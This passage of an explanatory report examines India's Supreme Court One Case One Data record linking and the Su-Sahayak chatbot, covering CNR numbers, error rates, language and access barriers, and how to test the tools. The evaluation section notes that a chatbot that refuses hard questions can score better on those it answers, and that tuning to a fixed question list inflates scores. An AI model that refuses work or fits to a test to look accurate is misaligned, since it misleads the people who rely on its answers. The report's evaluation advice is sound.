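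The circular does not use the name One Case One Data, but a letter from the Court's Secretary General, Bharat Parashar, connects it to the project. He sent the letter, the Supreme Court of India's *Mentioning CNR number in orders and judgments* (2026), to every High Court on 2 June. In the copy that Delhi High Court (2026) circulated in July, Parashar described the same ICMIS module as part of the project. He gave its primary objective as eliminating the errors made when staff retype data as a case moves up to the Supreme Court. That aim is narrower and easier to achieve than giving judges the "complete details" the Chief Justice promised them.

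The Delhi circular contains an error of this kind. The date of Parashar's letter is correct at the top (2 June) but wrong in the distribution list (2 February).

### Before the launch

Much of the lower courts' data was already in one place. In *Poor Digital Infrastructure of Judicial Portals* (2025), the Ministry of Law and Justice told Parliament that the National Data Centre receives copies of orders, judgments and cause lists from the Case Information System (CIS) in "near real-time". By July 2026, the National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG) gave access to more than 32.46 crore (324.6 million) cases, according to Khushi's *National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG)*. But a database can hold the records of a trial and its appeal without linking them.

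Siddarth Raman wrote in ThePrint's *Why India's court digitisation keeps failing* (2026) that when a district court case reaches a High Court, someone usually has to transport the lower court's paper record. Raman co-founded a legal technology company and is one of the people behind a service that republishes court data, so he knows the data's faults well and has a business interest in them.

On 29 January 2026, less than four months before the launch, the Chief Justice announced a "digital partnership" with various High Courts. According to The Hitavada's *CJI launches digital initiatives to enhance operational efficiency, reduce pendency* (2026), a shared platform would update a case's status when another court made an order in it, and would build a repository of pending cases. The May module collects a case's history when someone files in the Supreme Court, and the January platform would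 show courts any later orders. For instance, if the Supreme Court halted an eviction, the trial court could see the order without waiting for a lawyer to bring it. Neither the May circular nor Parashar's letter mentions the partnership, so it is unclear whether One Case One Data absorbed it.

### What "first time" can mean

The Chief Justice's "first time" claim needs to be read narrowly, because the NJDG already covered every tier of court. In *Court and Case Management Through NJDG* (2018), the Supreme Court's eCommittee, which oversees the eCourts project, described the grid as the database of "our entire judicial case data".

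Central government departments track their lawsuits in software called LIMBS. According to a help file in TaxGuru's *Reducing Delays in Litigation Management* (2023), LIMBS was by then linked to the district courts and to every High Court except Delhi's, and departments used CNR numbers to find their cases.

The new feature appears to be that the Supreme Court's own software can find a specific record in a lower court and copy it into a specific Supreme Court case. Smita Mutt, a researcher at DAKSH, expected considerably more. In ThePrint's *We're not ready for 'One Case One Data'* (2026), she wrote that a judge at any level could see the complete background of a case, including written submissions and evidence. The Chief Justice's words could be read that way, but the circular covers only "case-related data" and does not mention pleadings or evidence.

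### One land dispute, four records

The invented dispute between Kamala Shinde and Ganesh Kale shows which records the software has to link. Suppose that Shinde sued Kale in a taluka court in 2017 and won. Kale lost his appeals in the district court and, on 12 August 2026, in the High Court, then went to the Supreme Court. Every number in this table is invented, and so are the place codes in the first three CNR numbers.

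| Court | Case number | Title | CNR number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taluka court | Civil Suit 9301 of 2017 | Shinde v. Kale | MHZZ059901472017 |
| District court | Civil Appeal 9118 of 2019 | Kale v. Shinde | MHZZ019903622019 |
| High Court | Second Appeal 99412 of 2021 | Kale v. Shinde | HCZZ029973052021 |
| Supreme Court | Diary No. 99001 of 2026 | Kale v. Shinde | SCIN010990012026 |

In the taluka court's CNR number, MH is the state, ZZ the district, 05 the court establishment, 990147 the filing number and 2017 the year. Calcutta High Court gives this order, and the sample code on CitizenNest's unofficial page *Supreme Court of India* follows it. eCourtsIndia's *CNR number decoded* (2026), a private guide, starts the serial number two characters earlier, which doesn't fit the official order. Copying a CNR number is safer than working one out, especially as the filing number in it can differ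 from the registered case number.

Neither the circular nor Parashar's letter mentions a new number that would identify the dispute across courts. The module relies on the CNR numbers that courts already assign, so a separate record has to link these four.

The first link starts when Kale's lawyer enters the High Court's CNR number in the Proforma for First Listing, a form that comes with a new filing. Parashar called this number the "key trigger point" for automatic retrieval. ICMIS looks up the number, the High Court's database returns the details, and Section I-B enters them.

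Tracing the dispute further down requires the High Court's record to identify the district court appeal, and the district court's record to identify the taluka suit. The Registry has not explained how its module makes these links, but they must depend on what each court recorded about the case in the court below.

Since 1 September 2026, a further circular from Delhi High Court (2026) has required anyone who e-files a challenge there to a Delhi district court's order to give the CNR number of the district court case. The Supreme Court has only "encouraged" its own filers to do the same.

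### Getting the CNR number onto the order

A lawyer can look up a missing CNR number on the eCourts website, and the Registry's circular includes screenshots showing how. Copying it from the judgment would be easier, but in July 2026 Raman wrote that court documents almost never use the number. Parashar had asked the High Courts to put it in the heading of every order and judgment, on both digital and certified copies.

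Several High Courts responded in July. The Delhi High Court gave the instruction to its district courts, as did the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh's *Mentioning CNR Number on the left top in the heading portion* (2026). Orissa High Court (2026) also gave it to the staff who prepare certified copies.

Parashar also enclosed a manual for CIS, which has 14 standard templates for orders and judgments. A court employee selects the case, and the software fills in the CNR number, the parties, their advocates and the judge's name. The employee then edits the file and uploads it as a PDF. This should work well as long as people start from a fresh template, but someone who reuses an old order could leave its CNR number at the top, and the next court's software would then fetch the wrong case.

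### Which details have to match

A correct CNR number is enough to find a record. Filing numbers run in sequence, so one wrong digit can easily lead to another real case from the same court and year. The CNR number's 16 characters leave no room for a check digit, the extra digit that exposes typing mistakes in a bank card number.

The other fields therefore serve as a check. In Kale's case, the fetched record should show the Nagpur bench, Second Appeal 99412 of 2021, a decision on 12 August 2026 and the same two parties. If ICMIS returns a bail application instead, staff in Section I-B should notice the error. If it returns another second appeal that the same bench dismissed that day, only the case number and the parties' names will show that the record is wrong.

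Without a CNR number, the software or a clerk has to find the record by court, bench, case type, number and year, and all five have to match. Case type is the most likely to differ. Raman reports that district courts have used more than 800 case types, which the NJDG grouped into about 30. Shinde's suit could be a "Civil Suit" in one district and a "Regular Civil Suit" or "RCS" in another, and someone has to set up the software to treat these as the same.

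Once the links are in place, a registrar could check Kale's petition against the High Court's entry and count the filing deadline from the recorded date of judgment. A judge could see that the dispute began in 2017 and that Kale has lost three times. In criminal cases, the FIR details could show that two petitions by different people come from the same police investigation. The Registry has not published a picture of the screen, so these uses are inferred from the kinds of data the circular lists.

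### How errors add up

Shinde's dispute has three links: Supreme Court to High Court, High Court to district court, and district court to taluka court. If each link is right 95 per cent of the time, and a mistake in one does not change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. About one such dispute in seven would have at least one wrong link. If each link is right 99 per cent of the time, all three would be right in about 97 per cent of disputes.

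These rates are illustrative, because nobody has published the real ones. For 95 per cent of three-link chains to be fully right, each link would have to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time. The Delhi rule also covers appeals from a single High Court judge to a larger bench of the same court, which add a fourth link to some chains. If each link were right 95 per cent of the time, about 81 per cent of four-link chains would be fully right.

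Errors probably cluster, since a badly run records room will get many things wrong. If a chain has three links, each with a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the share of fully correct chains could be anywhere from 85 per cent, if no dispute has more than one error, to 95 per cent, if the same disputes have all the errors. Clustering therefore raises the national share of correct chains, but it leaves people from the worst-run courts with much less reliable histories than everyone else.

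An error also does more harm the higher it occurs in the chain. If the link between the taluka and district courts is wrong, the judges still have the correct High Court record, but if the top link is wrong, all the records below it come from an unrelated case, even if the lower links are correct. A missing link does less harm than a wrong one, because a blank field prompts someone to look for the record.

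Correct links can still lead to outdated information. *Karnataka High Court calls for integrated database of criminal cases* (Siddesh, October 2026) describes a police notice that proposed to enter a man in a register of habitual offenders, citing a pending FIR, although a court had acquitted him in that case a year earlier. The police had not checked the outcome, even though all High Courts had already implemented the Inter-operable Criminal Justice System, through which police, courts and prisons exchange data. The High Court quashed the notice and asked the police to study a platform that would combine police records with the eCourts database.

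### The state of the records

Automatic copying prevents typing errors by the Registry's staff, but it also copies the lower court's errors. *The Hindu* raised this problem two days after the launch in an editorial titled "Data and justice". According to Sanskriti IAS's *Summary of Important Editorials* (2026), the newspaper argued that the project's success depends on data standards because software practices and the quality of records vary across the district and subordinate courts. Ease My Prep's summary, *Data and justice* (2026), also lists the integrity of old records and compatibility with older systems among the newspaper's concerns. *The Hindu* added that standardised data could show administrators where cases get stuck.

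DAKSH's figures support the editorial. In the High Court data DAKSH examined, more than 70 per cent of writ and bail cases had "NA" in the field for the law under which the case was filed, and more than 80 per cent had it in the field for the outcome, Mutt wrote. She also wrote that five districts recorded the same case type in five different ways, and that some districts had no bail records under the expected case types. The software can still find a case by its CNR number when the outcome is missing, but the record then gives a Supreme Court judge less information.

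Some errors in records are harder to spot. Raman's *India's court websites are broken. It's becoming a justice crisis* (ThePrint, 2026) describes a court that uploaded an order in a civil writ petition to a criminal writ petition with the same number. In February 2026, Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Issues Directions To District Courts On Numbering Of Applications* reported that the High Court had to tell district courts to state in every order which applications they had decided and who had appeared.

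Electronic filing should help, because staff no longer have to copy details from paper, but most new cases are not e-filed. The Supreme Court e-Committee's *e-Committee Newsletter, May 2026* (2026) lists 366,245 e-filed cases among 2,448,780 new ones that month, or about 15 per cent. Its figures contain oddities, such as 2,356 e-filed cases out of 2,289 filed at the Assam seat of the Gauhati High Court. According to Raman, an electronic filing does not enter CIS as the court's working record, and registries still ask for paper.

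Raman reports that many courts find the national software, CIS, too rigid, and that some High Courts, such as Kerala's, have built their own systems instead of adapting it. Courts can use different programs with One Case One Data, but each program must return the same fields with the same meanings. That requires either a common standard or a separate translation for each court.

### Hard cases

A chain with one case at each level is the easy version.

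If the High Court had given each side part of what it wanted, Shinde and Kale might both have petitioned the Supreme Court. Their two diary numbers would then be linked to the same High Court CNR number. To record both petitions, the software would have to allow more than one Supreme Court case for each High Court case. It could then alert the Registry to the second petition, so that the same judges could hear both.

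A High Court may also hear several appeals together and decide them in one judgment, although each has its own CNR number. A lawyer may then challenge that judgment in all of the appeals or only one. Parashar asked for orders to include the CNR number of "each matter", but neither his letter nor the circular includes instructions on what to enter in this situation. The software also has to distinguish between appeals and cases that judges merely heard together. Raman recalls that the National Company Law Tribunal's website used to list unrelated cases as "connected matters".

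Raman writes that tribunals and consumer courts are not part of the infrastructure that the courts share, yet some of their disputes reach the Supreme Court. The circular covers only High Courts, district courts and the police data.

Sources disagree about whether a case keeps its number when it is transferred. eCourtsIndia's guide says the CNR number stays with a case throughout its life, while Raman writes that a case gets a new number as soon as it moves, even within the same court complex. Both could be right if the ordinary case number changes and the CNR number does not. The CNR number would then still contain the original court's code, and software that used it to locate the case would identify the wrong court. If the CNR number changes too, someone has to record the old one in the new file.

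Party names are as unreliable here as in the chatbot's searches, and Shinde's name also moves from the left of the title to the right when Kale appeals. A program that requires identical names will miss some of her cases, but one that accepts rough matches may join her case to another Shinde's. Names are more useful for checking matches that the software has made by number.

Old cases may exist only on paper or as scans. The government has digitised more than 753 crore (7.53 billion) pages, according to the Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026), but a judge said in a speech on the Singapore Courts website that India had hundreds of millions of undigitised paper records. ICMIS cannot fetch a scanned record until somebody enters the parties, dates and numbers, and Mutt points out that the pages may be handwritten, faded, in any of several languages,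 or full of abbreviations that only the local registry understands.

### What is still unpublished

Neither the Court nor the government has published the schema, which lists the fields that the courts exchange and the format of each. A High Court that runs its own software therefore cannot tell from public documents what it has to supply, and outsiders cannot tell whether "case-related data" includes more than names and dates.

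There is no public count of connected courts either. The circular refers to High Courts and district courts in general, and Parashar's request for CNR numbers went to all the High Courts, but an instruction to print a number does not prove that a court is connected. The e-Committee's May newsletter does not list One Case One Data in its contents, and the Press Information Bureau did not mention the project in its August account of court technology. That account describes a separate tool, built with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which extracts case data from e-filed petitions and flags defects. Developers were connecting it to ICMIS. The tool could one day compare what a lawyer wrote with what the lower court recorded, but the government has not announced such a use.

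The Court has not said which government departments will get access in return or what they will see. It also has not announced any public access to the linked records, so Shinde would have to look up each of her four cases separately. If she found that the Supreme Court had the wrong details for her High Court appeal, she would not know which court to ask for a correction. The Registry could correct its own copy, but if the mistake came from the High Court's database, ICMIS might fetch the wrong details again.

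## Who can use the chatbot, and what help others need

Su Sahay works best for someone who reads English, has an internet connection and already knows which case or service to ask about. A lawyer's clerk usually meets these conditions, but many litigants don't. The courts and the government run other services for these litigants, some of which can do more than the chatbot.

### Language

Su-Sahayak is best treated as an English-language tool. The Registry's manual is in English and does not mention a choice of languages. In October 2026, the chat window on the Hindi version of the Supreme Court of India's *Latest Updates* page still had English labels, including "Ask" and "AI Assistant Powered by VANI". These labels do not show whether the chatbot understands questions typed in Hindi. A user can test this by asking one whose answer they already know, such as the date of a court holiday. VANI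 supports translation, so the Court may be able to add Indian languages later.

According to the Press Information Bureau, the 2011 census counted 22 scheduled languages, which the Constitution lists, and 99 others. In February 2026, the bureau acknowledged that judges write mainly in English while many litigants use regional languages.

Someone who reads little English can learn to click the chatbot's Case Status button and type a diary number, and a neighbour can explain the short answer. The E-Services and FAQ buttons give explanations in English, so they are of little use to people who can't read them, though these people may most need the procedure explained.

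On 14 September 2026, Hindi Diwas (Hindi Day), the Court launched a Hindi service called Jan Soochna Seva ("public information service"). It offers simplified summaries of selected important judgments and orders, and audio and video bulletins of about 15 to 30 minutes, according to Business Standard's *SC launches Hindi information service 'Jan Soochna Seva' on Hindi Diwas* (2026). The New Indian Express' *‘For common cause’* (2026) adds that the bulletins are daily and link to the official judgment. The Court said the service was especially for people with disabilities, and that recordings would help those who struggle with long legal documents. The Court plans to add other Indian languages in stages.

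Jan Soochna Seva covers only the rulings the Court selects, so it is not a substitute for the chatbot for people who do not read English. A tenant might learn from a bulletin that the judges have changed the law on evictions, but not the date of her own hearing. If her case is in a lower court, she can look it up on the multilingual eCourts portal. If it is in the Supreme Court, she will probably need someone to read the English record to her.

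### The risk of machine translation

The Court also publishes full translations of judgments, which it produces with AI software called SUVAS. By March 2025 there were more than 83,000 translations in 18 languages, including 36,344 in Hindi, according to the Press Information Bureau. The other 17 languages averaged about 2,700 each. In September 2026 The New Indian Express reported about 30,000 Hindi translations, but that figure is probably out of date because it is lower than the earlier official count.

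At an arbitration event in Gujarat on 3 September 2026, Justice K.V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court gave an example of an AI translation error. After delivering his first judgment at the Court, he checked an AI translation of it into Hindi. *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (Thyagarajan and Joshi, 2026) reports that the judgment began with "leave granted", which the software translated into a phrase meaning that somebody had approved the litigant's holiday.

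"Leave granted" means that a special leave petition has become a full appeal, which the judges must decide with reasons. Without leave, they can dismiss the petition without giving reasons. If the judges granted leave in the invented case of Kale and Shinde, Shinde would have to defend her High Court victory in a full appeal, but she couldn't tell that from the Hindi phrase.

At least the holiday is absurd enough to make a reader suspicious. A plausible mistake is more dangerous. Take the phrase "stay vacated", which means that judges have lifted an order that was holding something up, such as an eviction. A translation that told a tenant "your stay continues" would read perfectly well and could cost him his home. (This example is invented.)

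Viswanathan joined the Court in 2023, so his example is probably about three years old, and a current language model would usually translate the phrase correctly. But a reader who can't check the English can't spot the exceptions. For Su-Sahayak, it would be safest to start by translating the text that rarely changes: the buttons, the stored answers and the names for the stages of a case. There is a limited amount of this text, so a human translator could check each item once. Orders are different every time, so the Court could offer reliable case status in Tamil or Marathi well before reliable translations of orders.

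### Internet access

Su-Sahayak is part of a website, and the Registry does not mention a telephone or text-message version in the circular or manual. A litigant therefore needs a device with internet access and enough confidence to use it.

DigiLocker, the government's online store for official documents, gives a rough idea of how many people have used a digital public service. According to Free Press Journal's *DigiLocker Crosses 72.43 Crore Users, UMANG Records 11.66 Crore Registrations* (2026), it had 72.43 crore (724.3 million) registered users in August 2026. That is about half of India's population, but it doesn't measure how many people are online, since many internet users have no account and some account holders needed help to open one. Registering once is also easier than finding a case on a court website.

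People without their own internet connection may live near one of India's more than 4 lakh (400,000) Common Service Centres, where an operator helps customers use government services online. An operator could open the Supreme Court's website for a litigant but may not know what a diary number is. Courts also send over 4 lakh text messages a day, which basic phones can receive.

A blind litigant with an internet connection may still be unable to use the chatbot. On its accessibility page, the Supreme Court of India says its website only partially complies with disability law and government guidelines, and warns that screen readers may have trouble with older PDFs and some tables. It doesn't say there whether the chat window works with a screen reader. The Court has an Accessibility Help Desk at its main building in New Delhi (telephone 011-23112828).

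### e-Sewa Kendras and mobile vans

The main alternative to a website is a help centre inside a court complex, called an e-Sewa Kendra. The Press Information Bureau reports that there were 2,584 of these centres on 30 June 2026, with 49 in the High Courts and 2,535 in the district courts. The same document also gives a figure of 1,806, but that figure appears in a list of achievements from the eCourts project's third phase and may leave out older centres.

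Some court complexes still have no centre. According to Mohanty (2026), in *What remains to be done in eCourts Phase-III*, the law minister listed a centre in every complex among the project's unfinished tasks on 7 December 2026. Mohanty also reports that 3,240 court complexes have video-conferencing equipment. If no complex has more than one centre, at least 650 have none.

Mobile e-Sewa vans take similar services to villages. The Chief Justice sent off the first 26 of a planned 73 vans from the Supreme Court on 4 September 2026, according to a press release from the court. The table compares the services promised to visitors in the press release and in the bureau's list.

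| Task | e-Sewa Kendra | Mobile van |
|---|---|---|
| Case status and next hearing date | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of orders | Sends copies by e-mail or WhatsApp, and handles online applications for certified copies | Provides access through official apps |
| Filing a case online | Scans the papers, adds the e-signature and uploads them | Helps with pleadings, applications and appeals |
| Court fees | Helps with online payment | Helps with online payment |
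| Video hearings | Explains how to set up and join one | Lets people take part from the van |
| Traffic fines | Settles them through virtual courts | Settles them on the spot |
| Free legal aid | Directs people to the right legal services body | Brings legal aid to the village |
| Settling a dispute out of court | Not listed | Hosts Lok Adalats, informal forums for settlement |
| Visiting a relative in prison | Books the appointment | Not listed |

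Both services cover the next hearing date, which is not on the list of what Su-Sahayak shows. It is unclear from the lists whether staff will look up Supreme Court cases, but staff can use the Court's website like anyone else. The larger difference is that a visitor can bring a court order to the counter and ask what to do with it. Staff can find the case number on the order, so the visitor doesn't have to know which of several numbers matters.

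High Courts have begun to use the vans. In October, Orissa High Court launched vans meant to help record the testimony of disabled and ailing witnesses where they live, according to LiveLaw's *Orissa High Court Launches Mobile e-Sewa Vans To Record Witness Testimonies* (2026). Rajasthan High Court launched three vans in November that offer video hearings, case information and free legal aid, according to Prokerala's *Rajasthan HC launches three e-seva mobile vans to provide judicial services* (2026).

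The full fleet would come to roughly one van for every ten districts, so most villages will see one rarely, if at all. The vans also depend on mobile networks, and 4G and 5G coverage is much worse in the remote and tribal areas they are meant for than in central Delhi, where the Chief Justice connected live to a High Court and a district court from inside one at the launch. The Court described this as proof that the equipment was ready for the field.

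### Not knowing what to ask

Even someone who reads English and has a good internet connection may not know what to type into the chatbot. Sunita Oraon, a hypothetical litigant in Jharkhand, is suing her brother-in-law over a field. She asked the district court to let her add a second plot to her claim, and the judge refused in a one-page order. She wants to know whether she can appeal.

Su Sahay is the wrong tool for a litigant who wants to know whether she can appeal a lower court's order, but she may not realise it. Case Status covers only Supreme Court cases, so her search finds nothing. The FAQ topics in the manual include court fees and virtual hearings, but not which orders people can appeal. The "Ask" box might explain appeals to the Supreme Court in general terms, but that court is two levels above the one that made her order. The chatbot also cannot tell her that she has asked about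 the wrong court unless its developers anticipated that mistake.

At an e-Sewa Kendra, staff can read the top of a litigant's order, see that it comes from the district court and find her next hearing date. They can also send her a copy of the order and direct her to the legal services authority. To decide whether to challenge the order, she needs legal advice, which is not on the centre's list of services.

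**A legal aid lawyer** can read the order itself. India's Code of Civil Procedure lists the interim orders that a party can appeal immediately, and an order refusing to let a party amend a claim is not on the list, so Oraon cannot appeal it immediately. But she could ask the High Court to intervene under its power to supervise lower courts, or wait and, if she loses the case, raise the point in her appeal against the final judgment. The lawyer would also ask whether the trial had begun when Oraon applied to amend her claim. Judges are much stricter about amendments after that point, which Oraon would not have known. As a woman, she can qualify for free legal aid whatever her income.

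People who can't reach a lawyer in person can try Tele-Law, a government service that provides legal advice by telephone and video. In August 2026, the Chief Justice said the service had given more than one crore (10 million) consultations, according to ANI's *CJI Surya Kant* (2026).

The government has a separate chatbot that is closer to what Oraon needs. Nyaya Setu, which the Vice-President and the law minister unveiled in spring 2026, accepts speech as well as text in several Indian languages. It is meant to explain legal processes, rights and next steps, according to Organiser's *Nyaya Setu AI Chatbot & “Dishika” Mascot launched* (2026). Oraon could describe her problem aloud without knowing its legal name. She should still check the answer with a lawyer, since the chatbot could correctly tell her that she cannot appeal but leave out both of her remaining options.

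### Whether a chatbot is access to justice

On launch day, the PTI report in ThePrint described the chatbot as a way to make access to justice easier. Six months later, on 21 November 2026, Senior Advocate Rajshekhar Rao told a conference in Jabalpur that "access to a chatbot is not access to justice". As quoted by Roy (2026), Rao was talking about AI in the courts generally, not about the Supreme Court's chatbot. He added that a translated document may not be translated correctly, and that one misunderstood word can change the basis of a judgment. Justice Bagchi, who had sat beside the Chief Justice at the launch, took part in the same session.

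In Samarkand on 1 October, the Chief Justice said technology could bring justice within the reach of millions, according to Webindia123's *AI can assist courts, but cannot replace judges* (2026). He gave Su-Sahayak as an example and argued that opening the Court's doors is not enough if people cannot find their way through its procedures.

Rao and the Chief Justice disagree less than Rao's line suggests. Rao accepted that AI could widen access to justice and take over some routine work. The Chief Justice warned that technology without safeguards may exclude the people it is supposed to serve. In August he called it a bridge, not a destination, and said that human contact remained vital in remote and tribal areas. Both insist that judges must decide cases, but this hardly applies to the chatbot, which does not decide any.

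The Chief Justice and Rao still differ over how much information is worth on its own. The Chief Justice treats a court that people can understand as part of access to justice, while Rao stresses that a wrong answer is worth little. Each is right about some users. The chatbot is useful to Shinde, who has a case number and needs a date, but Oraon gets nothing from it until she finds someone who can read her order.

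In August, the Chief Justice said that access to justice is not meaningful if poverty, disability, language or lack of awareness stands in the way, according to Hindustan Times' *Access to justice begins with dialogue, must ensure dignity and inclusion* (2026). The chatbot does not yet meet that standard, because an English-language chat window on a website does little about any of these barriers. It may still help some people who face them, through their lawyers. *Technology Has Democratised Legal Profession* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports the Chief Justice as saying that technology gives lawyers in smaller towns resources that they previously lacked. A lawyer in Nagpur who can check a Supreme Court case in a minute can pass the answer on in Marathi to a client who has never opened the website.

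## How to test whether the chatbot and the linked records work

By December 2026, neither the Supreme Court nor the National Informatics Centre (NIC) appeared to have published an evaluation, a usage count or a record of complaints for Su-Sahayak or One Case One Data, and no outside body appeared to have published a trial of either. The closest thing to an evaluation is the e-governance award that the chatbot won in 2026. According to the NIC, the award was for the Court's "adoption" of an AI chatbot, which doesn't show that the chatbot's answers are correct. The announcement doesn't name the body that gave the award or the criteria it used.

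Anyone who wants to know whether the tools work therefore has to test them or persuade the Court to do so. Testing them should be easier than testing most AI systems, because both tools mainly return facts that a tester can look up elsewhere, such as a case number or the date of an order.

### Why traffic is a poor measure

The Court may eventually publish a usage count for Su-Sahayak. The National Informatics Centre publishes one for VANI, the framework behind the chatbot, but its 1.35 crore (13.5 million) hits were counted before the chatbot's launch and may include other services, so they don't show how many people use Su-Sahayak.

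NIC doesn't define a hit. It also counts hits for its face-verification services, which other programs call automatically, so a hit may be a software request rather than a person's visit. If so, one litigant who clicks Case Status, chooses a search method and types a diary number could produce several hits. A litigant who gets the year wrong and starts again would produce more, so a confusing chatbot could get more hits than a clear one.

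The government reports on the eCourts project in much the same way. The factsheet that IANS summarised in August counts 4.18 crore (41.8 million) remote hearings and more than 1.25 crore (12.5 million) e-filed cases. These figures show that people use the services, but not how many hearings failed because nobody could hear the witness. For Su-Sahayak, a more useful statistic would be the share of searches that return nothing, broken down by search method. If party-name searches failed far more often than diary-number searches, the developers would know to improve how it handles spelling.

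### What tests of other public chatbots found

New York City's MyCity chatbot shows how far an operator's figures can differ from an auditor's. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions. The following spring, journalists found it advising companies to break the law. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024).

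The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) disputes the city technology office's later claim that more than 95 per cent of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The office had based its percentage on a narrower count of recorded prompts. When the auditors used the number of questions people had asked, the rates for August 2025 fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement".

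The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them rated an answer. Fifty of the ratings, or 71 per cent, were negative. The office instead put negative feedback at about 2.25 per cent of all responses. Both percentages probably describe the same complaints, since 50 out of 2,200 is about 2.3 per cent. Neither is an error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, and a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

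When the New York City Comptroller's team asked the city's chatbot how a business should dispose of its trash, it replied that it had no information. The team asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. The chatbot failed to answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the testers wrote "5 year old kid". In the office's own review, the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have been able to answer, including one about who the mayor was.

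Su-Sahayak's buttons should not have the consistency problem, but its "Ask" box might, and many litigants write English as a second or third language. The argument over percentages would apply to any chatbot, including one with only menus.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that New York responded to the early criticism by adding disclaimers, improving some answers and, it seems, limiting the kinds of questions the chatbot would take. A chatbot that refuses hard questions can score better on the ones it still answers, so a test has to count the refusals. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about five weeks after the audit.

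Alaska's chatbot is a closer comparison because a court system commissioned it. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) explains probate, the process of transferring a dead person's property. The court's team wrote 91 questions for AVA and graded its answers for accuracy and clarity. The developer then revised the system. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that AVA sent people looking for legal help to the alumni network of an Alaskan law school, although the state has no law school.

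Grading 91 answers by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. NBC News describes a mix of common questions, complicated ones and some that AVA had got wrong. The list is useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but it is too short to measure accuracy. A chatbot that answered 16 randomly chosen questions perfectly could still have a true error rate as high as 17 per cent.

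The Alaskan team planned to finish AVA in three months, but the project took well over a year. By the time AVA opened to the public in January 2026, the court had given up on matching what its human helpline staff do. Neither account of the project includes an accuracy score, but the Supreme Court of India could copy two of the court's practices. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, each answer links to the pages it relies on, and the court keeps transcripts, which it may let outside organisations audit for a published report. The transcripts would also give testers real questions from the public.

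A legal education charity in British Columbia published accuracy scores for its chatbot, Beagle Plus. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, accuracy began at 70 per cent with an early language model and rose to 90 per cent with a better one. It reached 99 per cent after the developers improved the search, filtered the answers and brought in legal reviewers. The account doesn't give the number of questions or state whether the developers used the same ones throughout. If a team keeps correcting a chatbot until it passes a fixed list of questions, the chatbot will score well on that list even if it answers other questions badly. Testers should therefore hold back some questions that the developers never see.

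Of the Beagle Plus users who responded, 79 per cent found it helpful. That is encouraging, but an early version repeated the false belief that private car sales are always final, and a user who got that answer might well have called it helpful.

### Studies of legal question answering

Research on language models and Indian law is relevant to the "Ask" box and to any guidance the chatbot generates, but hardly at all to a search by diary number.

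Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, had advanced law students rate work by several models and a junior lawyer. The models often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting and at spotting legal issues, but they frequently invented material in specialised research. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, tested models on Indian law examinations, including the one for Advocates-on-Record. The leading models regularly passed the multiple-choice papers, but no model beat the top human candidate on long written answers, which lawyers graded without knowing who or what had written them. Among other problems, the graders noted mistakes in procedure and in citing authorities.

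Both studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so their results are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. The same caution applies to the 17 to 33 per cent range that *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) cites from an earlier study of hallucination in specialised legal tools. The two studies are more useful for deciding what to test. Procedure is a large part of what Su-Sahayak explains, so a tester should ask more questions about it than about general law.

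Some published scores don't measure whether answers are correct. *Lightweight Domain Adaptation of a Large Language Model for Legal Assistance* (2025) reports a mean score of 76.90 per cent on 150 Indian legal questions, based on how close each answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Such a method could rate "You have 30 days to appeal" and "You have 90 days to appeal" as very similar, but a litigant who acts on the wrong one could lose the case.

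*Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Legal Question Answering over Indian Supreme Court Judgments* (2026) reports "faithfulness" scores between 0.951 and 0.991 for three models on criminal law. These scores measure whether an answer agrees with the passages the software retrieved, so an answer based on the wrong passage can be faithful and still be wrong. The same systems scored only 0.377 to 0.441 on the relevance of the retrieved material. Language models did all the scoring, and the paper acknowledges that they may have missed errors in legal reasoning that a person would catch.

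The European law benchmark introduced in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* is better suited to testing a public chatbot. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) used its 317 expert-validated questions to study errors in individual claims as well as in whole answers. Fifty-five of the questions are the kind a citizen would ask, and 13 contain a false premise. For Su-Sahayak, one such question might be "When will the Supreme Court hear my taluka court case?", asked by somebody who has no case in the Supreme Court, and the right answer would correct that mistake.

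### A test of the chatbot

The Supreme Court of India manual is the natural starting point because it lists what each button is supposed to do. Forty questions for each of the five buttons would make 200, and the "Ask" box needs a separate set. The case numbers should be drawn at random from the Court's records, and the procedural questions should come from people who deal with litigants, such as e-Sewa Kendra staff.

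| Part of the chatbot | What to ask | What to check it against | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Status | Pending cases, using all five search methods | The ordinary Case Status page, then the latest order | Another person's case, or "no record" for a pending one |
| Cause List | Some cases with a hearing that week and some without | The published lists and any later notices | A wrong hearing date, or a missed hearing |
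| Orders and Judgments | Recent and older orders | The order itself | An order from a different case |
| E-Services | Every service on the menu | The Court's rules and forms | A wrong instruction that makes someone miss a deadline |
| FAQ | Every topic on the menu | The rules, fee tables and calendar | A wrong fee, or a wrong date for a court holiday |
| "Ask" box | Questions in litigants' own words | The rules, with a lawyer marking | A wrong limitation period |

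The first check for Case Status catches faults in the chatbot or its copy of the data, and the second catches wrong or late entries by the Registry.

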